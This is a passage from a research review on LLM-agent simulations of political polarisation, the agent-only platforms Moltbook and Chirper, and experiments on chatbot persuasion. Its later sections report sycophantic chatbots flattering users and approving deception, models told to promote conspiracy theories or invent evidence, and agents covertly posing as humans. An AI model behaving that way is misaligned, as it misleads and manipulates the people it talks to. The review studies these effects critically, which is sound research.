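Wang and colleagues gave their agents random personality traits but did not test whether the mix of traits mattered. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the mix systematically in 991 simulations of 100 agents each, with six topics and six language models. He described each agent by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agents could follow and unfollow one another, and the feed favoured popular posts and authors with similar opinions.

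Groups with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less separated into camps. Members of groups with similar personalities tended to agree, with little contact across the few divisions that remained. Which groups look more polarised therefore again depends on how polarisation is measured.

The effect of one trait could also depend on another. Raising openness increased polarisation among disagreeable agents and reduced it among agreeable ones. The same interaction appeared in a second family of models, though the estimate for the main model depended heavily on a few runs. If the interaction is real, a simulation that makes all its agents agreeable could get the direction of an effect wrong.

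Bin Tareaf also gave the agents estimation problems to see whether less polarised groups would make worse judgements. They did not, and groups with more contact across camps were more accurate. However, the groups compared had different mixes of personalities, which may have caused both the contact and the accuracy.

### Looking right without matching people

A simulation can produce camps and echo chambers for reasons that have nothing to do with people, such as the political leaning of the model. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues ran the same simulation about COVID-19 vaccines with two models. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents drifted towards a consensus in favour of vaccination. A researcher who used only one of these models could therefore have reached a different conclusion about the platform depending on which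 one they used.

The choice of model also mattered in the reproduction by Sarangi and colleagues. In a version where agents could post, repost, reply and like, the final NCI was 0.411 with GPT-4o-mini and −0.110 with Qwen3.5-4B. The Qwen agents' opinions still spread apart, but neighbours did not come to hold similar opinions, so there were no echo chambers in the original sense.

Small design choices also affected the results. GPT-4o-mini agents were normally reminded of their previous opinion. Removing this reminder lowered final polarisation from 2.990 to 2.695, and opinions changed more than twice as much from one step to the next. Simplifying the agents' memory as well lowered polarisation to 2.391 and the NCI to 0.120. Nobody knows which version best matches how people remember their own opinions.

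Prompt wording can determine whether a feed algorithm appears to work. In another experiment, Sarangi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B agents to compare a chronological feed with a recommendation algorithm trained on Twitter data. With a limit of 12 actions per session, agents came close to the limit under both feeds, with no significant difference between them. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions under the algorithm and 15.6 under the chronological feed, but both figures were implausibly high because the feed contained only ten posts. When the researchers told agents to act realistically and reason first, activity dropped to about two actions and the difference disappeared.

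A third problem, which also affects the study by Piao and colleagues, is that agents may be imitating accounts of echo chambers in their model's training data. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised a similar objection to the naming-game experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that such contamination is an important problem, but maintains that it does not explain the main results. That defence is easier to make for naming games, in which agents choose arbitrary letters, than for simulations of American politics, a subject the training data covers at length.

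Researchers often do little to rule out these explanations. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour. Fifteen had only subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable or resembled a familiar social pattern. Researchers drew their conclusions from a single run in most of the 35. The journal version is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

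They recommend judging a model by its operational validity, meaning whether it is accurate enough in the respects that matter for its purpose. For testing a feed algorithm, it matters far more that agents react to posts, and follow the people who wrote them, when people would than that the agents' own posts read like real tweets. Even a relevant check can be too weak. Wang and colleagues noted that agents with more suggestible personalities changed their opinions more, by 1.09 points on average compared with 0.83, as psychological research would predict. But with only 50 agents and so much variation between them, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

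By this standard, Larooij and Törnberg's platform is only partly validated. They found the same general patterns with two other language models, so the patterns are less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But they compared the results with well-known patterns on social media, not with measurements of how particular people behave. The clustering may also be too strong. The share of simulated ties within a political group was far higher than the share of like-minded content in a typical Facebook feed. Ties and content aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

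Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as a minimal model, meant to explore a mechanism rather than match reality in detail. Their review had questioned this defence. A minimal model is useful because anyone can see why it behaves as it does, which is not possible with a language model. Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, later used a model with simple rules instead. Users left a community only when almost everyone there disagreed with them, but each departure left the remaining minority more isolated, so more of them left. This could make mixed communities nearly uniform. Personalised feeds sometimes slowed the process because they kept dissatisfied users from leaving. This model may also be wrong about people, but its assumptions are easy to see and test.

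Simulations can also be checked against real data. Gu and colleagues compared theirs with networks of about 1,000 highly active users in each of three datasets from X and Bluesky. Language-model agents reproduced the structure of the networks and users' changes of stance better than formula-based models did. This evidence is limited to highly active users, and it doesn't show that the agents would respond to a new feed as real users would.

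Bin Tareaf's simulations included an easier check, in which agents discussed a neutral topic as well as the political ones. If a personality prompt also changes answers on the neutral topic, it may be changing how agents use the rating scale rather than their political opinions. Using this check, Bin Tareaf found that one apparent disagreement between models came from their style of answering.

### Screening ideas before human trials

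Simulations could still help researchers decide which ideas deserve an expensive trial with people, since they would only need to rank the ideas roughly correctly. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, with 13,835 agents that read real posts from X. The researchers aimed to increase engagement with reliable news, not to reduce polarisation.

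Agents in the control group liked, reposted or otherwise acted on news 0.027 times per step. The figure rose to 0.227 when the researchers added two news posts to each feed of 40, and to 0.363 when they added four. Attributing the two posts to celebrities gave 0.347. Placing them in the first and third positions had the largest effect, with a figure of 1.618.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news posts to agents' feeds with the results of a field experiment on people. The two studies measured different behaviour, so the researchers divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. The two added posts made up 5% of a 40-post feed, and news's share of agents' actions rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 1.1% to 7.6%, a ratio of about 1.3. The human experiment also found an increase, with a similar ratio.

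This is better evidence than believability, but it covers only one of the three ideas. The researchers did not compare how a post's position in the feed affects agents with how it affects people, and this may be where the two differ most. An agent receives all 40 posts in a single prompt, and language models can give extra weight to whatever comes first. People also favour the top of a feed, but not necessarily to the same degree, so the winning idea's advantage is the least certain.

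Screening could also reject good ideas. A company that wanted to show users more opposing views would probably have dropped the plan after Larooij and Törnberg's simulation but pursued it after the one by Sarangi and colleagues. Before trusting a ranking, researchers should at least check that it stays the same with different models, prompts and outcome measures.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the first direct comparisons of several alternative feed algorithms on multiple platforms. These human data make a stricter test of simulations possible. Researchers could publish a simulation's ranking of such algorithms before a trial begins, then check whether the ones it ranked highest did best in the trial.

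## Moltbook and Chirper: platforms where only AI agents post

In most of the simulations so far, one research team wrote every agent's prompt. On Moltbook and Chirper, thousands of people set up agents for their own reasons, and the agents post to one another in public. Researchers can observe these platforms but can't control them, so it is much harder to find out why agents post what they do.

### How Moltbook works

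Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit, and Meta later bought it. The site admits only AI agents as members. They post in topic communities, comment on posts, and upvote or downvote.

Most agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent joins:

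1. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions for the agent.
2. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and the owner confirms it by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that it runs at regular intervals. Each time, it downloads the current steps from Moltbook, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

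Owners write the agent's personality into a file and can tell it what to post at any time. Moltbook controls the agents' checklist, which strongly affects their behaviour. When the site capped new agents' activity on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook issued a new checklist instructing agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. Even after upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, but the sudden drop in new agents' activity is hard to explain without the cap.

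It is unclear how many people are behind the agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled exactly one agent. The findings may differ because many registered agents never became active, or because one person can open several X accounts. The typical owner account had no followers, and 98.8% of owner accounts had no profile picture of their own.

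Most agents soon stopped posting and commenting. Of those that had done so at least five times by 9 March, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days. But others replaced them, and one public archive of the site grew from 673,127 posts on 5 March to 2,894,804 on 6 May. The October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents.

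### Did the agents become more alike?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for convergence in posts up to 8 February. They turned each post $p$ into an embedding $\mathbf{v}_p$ and averaged the embeddings of all $N_t$ posts from day $t$:

$$\mathbf{c}_t=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{p}\mathbf{v}_p$$

They then compared the daily averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. After the first few days, the similarities between daily averages were close to 1, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Both can be true because averaging hides the differences between posts. If every day brings equal numbers of posts on ten unrelated topics, the daily averages match perfectly, but the average similarity between two posts is only 0.1.

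The stable average is weak evidence that the community settled down, because an average of many posts varies less than an average of a few. Suppose agents draw their posts from the same unchanging mix every day, and two random posts have an average similarity of $s$. The similarity between two daily averages is then roughly

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

With $s=0.1$, this gives 0.53 for 10 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook grew from 19 interacting agents on its first day to more than 23,000 a week later, so growth alone could explain much of the stabilisation.

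The tests on individual agents are more informative. For each agent $a$ with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half:

$$\Delta S_a=\cos(\mathbf{c}_a^{\text{late}},\mathbf{c}_{\text{all}})-\cos(\mathbf{c}_a^{\text{early}},\mathbf{c}_{\text{all}})$$

A positive value means the agent moved towards the average of the whole platform, $\mathbf{c}_{\text{all}}$. The values centred on zero, so agents were about as likely to move away from the average as towards it.

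Votes made no visible difference either. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were closer to the best-scoring posts than to the worst-scoring ones. The result was the same when they shuffled the scores.

Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what the agent posted later. The researchers measured how similar the agent's posts were to the post it had commented on, using its 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after. Similarity changed no more than it did for a random post from the same day. This baseline accounts for the fact that two agents can start writing about the same news without influencing each other.

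These tests cover less than two weeks, and only very active agents wrote enough posts for the last one. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. A post for AI rights and a post against them could have similar embeddings, so an agent could reverse its opinion with little effect on these measures. The tests show that agents kept writing about much the same topics, but they don't show whether the agents kept their opinions.

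The agents may also have failed to adapt simply because they read or received little feedback. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist had no step for agents to read replies to their own posts until the March redesign, and more than half of all posts received no upvotes.

### Comments without conversation

On Moltbook, agents rarely answered each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. Only 3.3% of ties between agents were mutual, compared with 22% of follower ties on Twitter. An automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between a comment and the text above it in 64.6% of cases, and found disagreement in 0.01%.

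*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming ties in a snapshot from 2 February. Hou and Ji call this inequality extreme, though attention was even more concentrated on the simulated platform of Larooij and Törnberg. Li and colleagues found that the most central agents changed from day to day. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, and only one of these received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

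By some measures the site still looks like a human community. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report that a few agents and posts account for much of the activity, and that attention to a post fades over time, as on human forums. Such patterns can evidently arise without members influencing one another's opinions.

Moltbook is also a poor place to look for political camps, because agents wrote little about politics. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 2.5% of posts as political and 1% as political propaganda. Fifty agents wrote about half of the propaganda. Most comments under it (69%) were neither political nor propaganda, so there was little sign that other agents took up the message. A later section covers deliberate campaigns by agents.

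### Replies to negative posts

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, June 2026) reported that negative posts attracted more comments than neutral ones (1.54 against 0.43 on average), but that most replies to the negative posts were neutral. The researchers used a language model to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive.

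Their own control suggests a different interpretation. The researchers also matched replies to posts and comments at random, which shows what the replies to negative content would look like if the tone of that content had no influence:

| Replies to negative content | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual replies | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Replies matched at random | 19.7% | 53.8% | 26.5% |

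Neutral replies were no more common than chance would predict, because most comments on Moltbook are neutral anyway. Negative replies were ten percentage points more common than chance would predict, so some negativity carried over, although it didn't dominate. When the researchers removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies fell to 23.5%, so those agents may be responsible for part of the effect.

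A neutral reply does not necessarily calm a discussion, since it may have nothing to do with the post. The comparison of comment numbers is also uncertain. The archive held only 1.5 million comments by May, while Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected 6.7 million by early March. If the archive was more likely to include comments on some kinds of posts than others, the advantage of negative posts in comment numbers could be partly an artefact.

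### Who was behind the viral posts?

Moltbook became famous because agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and call for the end of humanity. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of this. His method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that posts automatically should do so at fairly regular intervals, whereas an owner can intervene at any time. He measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

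$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.16 and the second has one of 1.2. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

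He then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. Irregular accounts were the first to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but such posts became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's instructions. It remained unclear where the talk of a secret language began.

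None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 15.3% of agents were in that category, so six accounts picked at random would include none of them 37% of the time.

Irregular timing is also an unreliable sign of a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active had irregular timing, though many acted at intervals of less than a minute and were almost certainly automated. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during the shutdown, would have a CoV of about 1 if the 44-hour gap counted as an interval. Moltbook also changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes during the study, which could make a fully automatic agent look irregular.

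Li treats the restart as confirmation of the method, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. But elsewhere in the paper he writes that the automatic agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. These two claims can't both be right, so the percentages of autonomous and human-influenced agents are rough guesses at best.

Other evidence also points to human involvement. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Four accounts also wrote 32% of all comments in Li's main sample, nearly all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart,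 which suggests a coordinated script.

An opinion on Moltbook can therefore come from an owner's request, the agent's personality file, the site's instructions, the language model's leaning or the posts of other agents. Only the last would show that agents influenced one another, and readers can't tell from a public post which source was responsible. Without records of the prompts, neither a shared belief nor a sudden wave of hostility is good evidence that agents formed an opinion spontaneously. The same problem affects the results on convergence, because owners with different interests could keep their agents' posts diverse even if the agents would otherwise become more alike.

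### A year on Chirper

Chirper gave people less control. They could write a character's backstory, but the agent then chose its own actions, such as posting, searching, liking or following. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) followed 32,000 English-language agents from April 2023 to May 2024 and analysed 7 million posts.

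The agents showed homophily. They were on average 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random outsiders, based on embeddings of their posts. They were also 1.91 times as similar to the agents they followed as to agents they had no tie with. The second figure is a ratio of similarities, but the paper wrongly describes it as a greater likelihood of following similar agents.

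Hashemi and Macy also found signs of social influence. Agents became more alike the longer one had followed the other, with similarity rising about sixfold in a year. Agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less over time. Hashemi and Macy attribute this drift to interaction, but Fadel and colleagues found that agents can drift even when run alone.

### Influence or similarity?

Connected agents can be alike because they influenced each other or because similar agents chose to connect. Hashemi and Macy checked whether agents were already similar when one followed the other, which would suggest selection, and whether they grew more similar afterwards, which would suggest influence. Similarity also grew after the follow among 4,805 agents without backstories, so shared backstories can't fully explain the growth.

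This is a sensible approach, but it doesn't fully separate the two. As the paper defines it, an agent's embedding is the average of all its posts, including those it wrote after following someone. Later influence could therefore inflate the apparent similarity at the start. The growth in similarity also needs a comparison with pairs that never connected, because everyone on the platform might have become more alike. A better estimate of influence would be

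$$I=(T_{\text{late}}-T_{\text{early}})-(U_{\text{late}}-U_{\text{early}})$$

where $T$ is the average similarity of tied pairs and $U$ that of untied pairs that were equally similar at the start. Suppose tied pairs rise from 0.05 to 0.30, a sixfold increase, while untied pairs rise from 0.05 to 0.25. Only 0.05 of the increase is then specific to tied pairs.

Even this calculation can make similarity look like influence. Two agents that play cryptocurrency traders might follow each other and then both write about a price crash. They would become more alike than most unconnected pairs, although neither had affected the other. Random assignment, which Bail and colleagues used in their Twitter experiment, solves this problem. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their study is descriptive and can't establish causes.

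They also tried to predict each agent's political side. A model that used only the backstory scored 64.2 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and adding the posts and opinions of neighbours raised this to 69.2. The gain doesn't show which explanation is right, since information about neighbours would help prediction under either one.

### Political sides on Chirper

To measure ideology, the researchers selected 168,591 posts containing political terms. Three versions of GPT-4o mini, instructed to take a liberal, a conservative and a moderate perspective, classified each post, and the post got the label that most of them chose. An agent's score was the average of its posts, with liberal posts counted as 1, conservative ones as −1 and moderate ones as 0. The network analysis included only agents with at least five political posts and a score of at least 0.25 or at most −0.25. This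 left 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents.

| Measure | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Ties between sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Ties within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity (0 means no sorting) | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude that Chirper agents cluster less by political side than people do but are more polarised. The comparison of polarisation calls for caution because their selection removed agents near the middle, which would raise most measures of polarisation, and because the human figures come from several different studies.

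The measures of ties seem to conflict. If agents connected at random, about 26% of ties would cross between the two sides, given their sizes. A ratio of 0.34 means that only about 9% did, which looks like strong separation. Assortativity, which also accounts for how many ties each side has, indicates only weak sorting. Both can be true if conservative agents had few ties of any kind, since ties to them would then be rare regardless of political preference.

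The researchers also report that agents were divided over humans, with many average scores near −1 (hostile) or 1 (friendly). But an agent with a single post about humans can only score −1, 0 or 1, so some of these extremes may reflect a lack of posts. Only 91 agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, compared with 1,833 that used #AIRights.

These political scores combine posts from the whole year. They describe how divided the agents were, but don't show whether interaction made them more divided.

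### Why the two platforms differ

Agents seem to influence each other on Chirper but not on Moltbook, partly because the studies measured influence differently. Li and colleagues tested the effect of commenting on a single Moltbook post, while Hashemi and Macy looked at ties on Chirper that could last for months. A weak influence might be undetectable after one comment but become substantial over a year of reading the same accounts. He and colleagues found no steady convergence on Chirper in its first few weeks either.

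The feeds also gave agents different opportunities to influence one another. On Moltbook, 86% of first contacts between two agents came from a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, and early instructions told agents to follow others only rarely. Chirper agents could search for topics and follow whomever they liked, so they had more chance to meet the same agents repeatedly. Choosing contacts can sort agents into groups even if none of them changes its opinion, as in the simulation by Piao and colleagues.

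Memory probably matters too, because an agent that can't recall an earlier exchange is unlikely to be influenced by it later. But researchers disagree about which platform's agents had memory. Hashemi and Macy describe a record of past posts and actions on Chirper, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents had no lasting memory between sessions. Li and colleagues list Moltbook agents as having memory and Chirper agents as lacking it. Moltbook agents run on their owners' computers, so their memory may vary by owner.

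The two platforms also handled personas differently. Chirper included an agent's backstory in every prompt, which should have kept the agent in character, but agents' posts still moved away from their backstories. On Moltbook, owners wrote the personality files, but 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 97.9% never posted in a community that matched their description. Owners could also change an agent's instructions or dictate a post at any time, which could interrupt any gradual influence from other agents.

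## Experiments in which AI agents influence people

The studies of Moltbook and Chirper lacked random assignment. In experiments with people, researchers can randomly assign some participants to talk to an AI agent and others to a control group, then compare the two groups' opinions. Most of these experiments involve one person and one chatbot, but a few have placed people in groups or networks.

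### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

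On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group, and 15.2 points among participants who had disagreed with that side. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

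| Change | Additional persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 |

A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the best. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so persuasive chatbots are not limited to large companies.

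The persuasive models mostly had in common that they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. But models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product and not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence, more of its claims were false, but it was no more persuasive.

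The 9.4-point shift is hard to compare with the smaller shift of about 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues produced by changing people's feeds for a week. Piccardi and colleagues measured long-held feelings towards a political party, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured a position on a single policy minutes after a model had argued for it. The chatbot participants were also paid and had agreed to have the conversation, whereas many people on a real platform would stop reading.

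Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) is some evidence against this explanation, because it found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. Chatbots were more persuasive than skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

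### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. The average believer's confidence dropped by about 20%, and the experiment with follow-up surveys found no sign of a rebound after two months.

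These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a drop of about 20% and an effect after two months. Brendan Nyhan, who worked on the Facebook experiment described earlier, has independently reproduced the result twice with students, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

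It is unclear why this effect lasted when more than half of the effect on political opinions disappeared within a month. One possibility is that people keep hearing arguments for both sides of a political issue but seldom hear new evidence for an old conspiracy theory.

The effect seems to come from the chatbot's arguments. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and beliefs fell in most versions. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and what participants were told about their partner made no significant difference.

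*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference for theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew that their partner was an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought it was a person. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Such people may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them would exaggerate the gap, although they had started with similar beliefs. If the difference is real, agents that pose as people, as in the covert Reddit experiment covered in a later section, could be more persuasive than agents that disclose that they are AI.

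The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people were not inherently less susceptible to a model arguing for a conspiracy theory than to one arguing against it. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the promotion. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

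Debunking can narrow differences between people if those with the most extreme beliefs move furthest. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Some of this pattern may be statistical, because people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme second one even without debunking.

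### Chatbots that agree with their users

Most chatbots outside experiments have no instruction to change anyone's mind, and they may instead reinforce the views users already hold through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict, people were less willing to take responsibility for the conflict.

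*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot that affirmed their view and others to one that questioned it (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). A control group talked about cats and dogs.

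*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are much smaller than the 9.4 points in the UK study, but people who were already on one side had less room to move further.

In the third experiment, Rathje's team separated the effects of flattery and facts. A chatbot that validated people without offering facts made them no more extreme than one that disagreed without facts. When both chatbots supplied facts, the flattering one made people more extreme. One-sided information therefore seems to have changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased, so they had little reason to correct for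 its slant.

However, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The experiments show what a deliberately flattering chatbot can do, but are weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use.

### How one chatbot can divide people or bring them together

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that a policy works, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Both consider an argument for the policy twice as likely to come up if the policy works, and an argument against it twice as likely to come up if it doesn't. If a person's initial probability is $p$, and the chatbot gives $F$ arguments for the policy and $A$ against, Bayes' rule gives the new probability $p'$:

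$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times 2^{\,F-A}$$

If the chatbot gives Ann and Ben the same three arguments for the policy and one against, each person's odds rise fourfold. Ann moves to 86% and Ben to 73%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. If it flatters each of them instead, Ann still hears three arguments for and one against, but Ben hears one for and three against. Ann moves to 86% and Ben to 14%, a gap of more than 70 points.

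Ann and Ben both reason correctly from what they hear, but they mistakenly treat the arguments as a fair sample when the chatbot has selected them to match the listener. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this point mathematically and tests it with a task in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Someone might guess "even numbers" when the rule is "increasing numbers". A chatbot that offers 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12 makes this person more confident but no closer to the truth, whereas 3, 5, 9 would reveal the mistake. In the experiment, unmodified GPT had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses.

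Giving everyone the same arguments can widen differences at first. If Ann and Ben had started at 20% and 5%, they would have moved to 50% and 17%, and the gap between them would have grown from 15 to 33 points. But with enough arguments for the same side, both would eventually approach certainty, whereas flattery would keep their views apart however long they talked.

A chatbot's flattery can divide people politically only if the chatbot can infer which side each user is on. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. A chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may therefore be more likely to divide its users than one without it.

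The best evidence on whether ordinary chatbots push people apart comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to make the decision without a chatbot, with an ordinary one or with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

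The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. There was at least weak statistical evidence of convergence in ten of the 30 decisions, and of divergence in only one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move people apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence, but its users still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot.

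Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Suppose Ben in the example assumes that any chatbot will give him three arguments for his side and one against, whatever the truth is. He then learns nothing from hearing exactly that. If the chatbot gives him two on each side, he should conclude that his case is weaker than he thought. So a mildly flattering chatbot can move people away from their initial leaning. People who rarely used AI converged less, which fits this explanation because they would have had less experience of how chatbots flatter.

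These results conflict less with those of Rathje's team than they first appear to. In both studies, an ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme. The results differ mainly for the deliberately flattering versions, perhaps because the topics were different. Advice about an investment can contain useful information that the person lacked, while people discussing abortion have usually heard the main arguments and may care more about which side they are on. The findings on what people like also seem to conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Rathje's preferred the flattering chatbot to a disagreeable one. Both findings would make sense if people want a chatbot that is friendly but not fawning.

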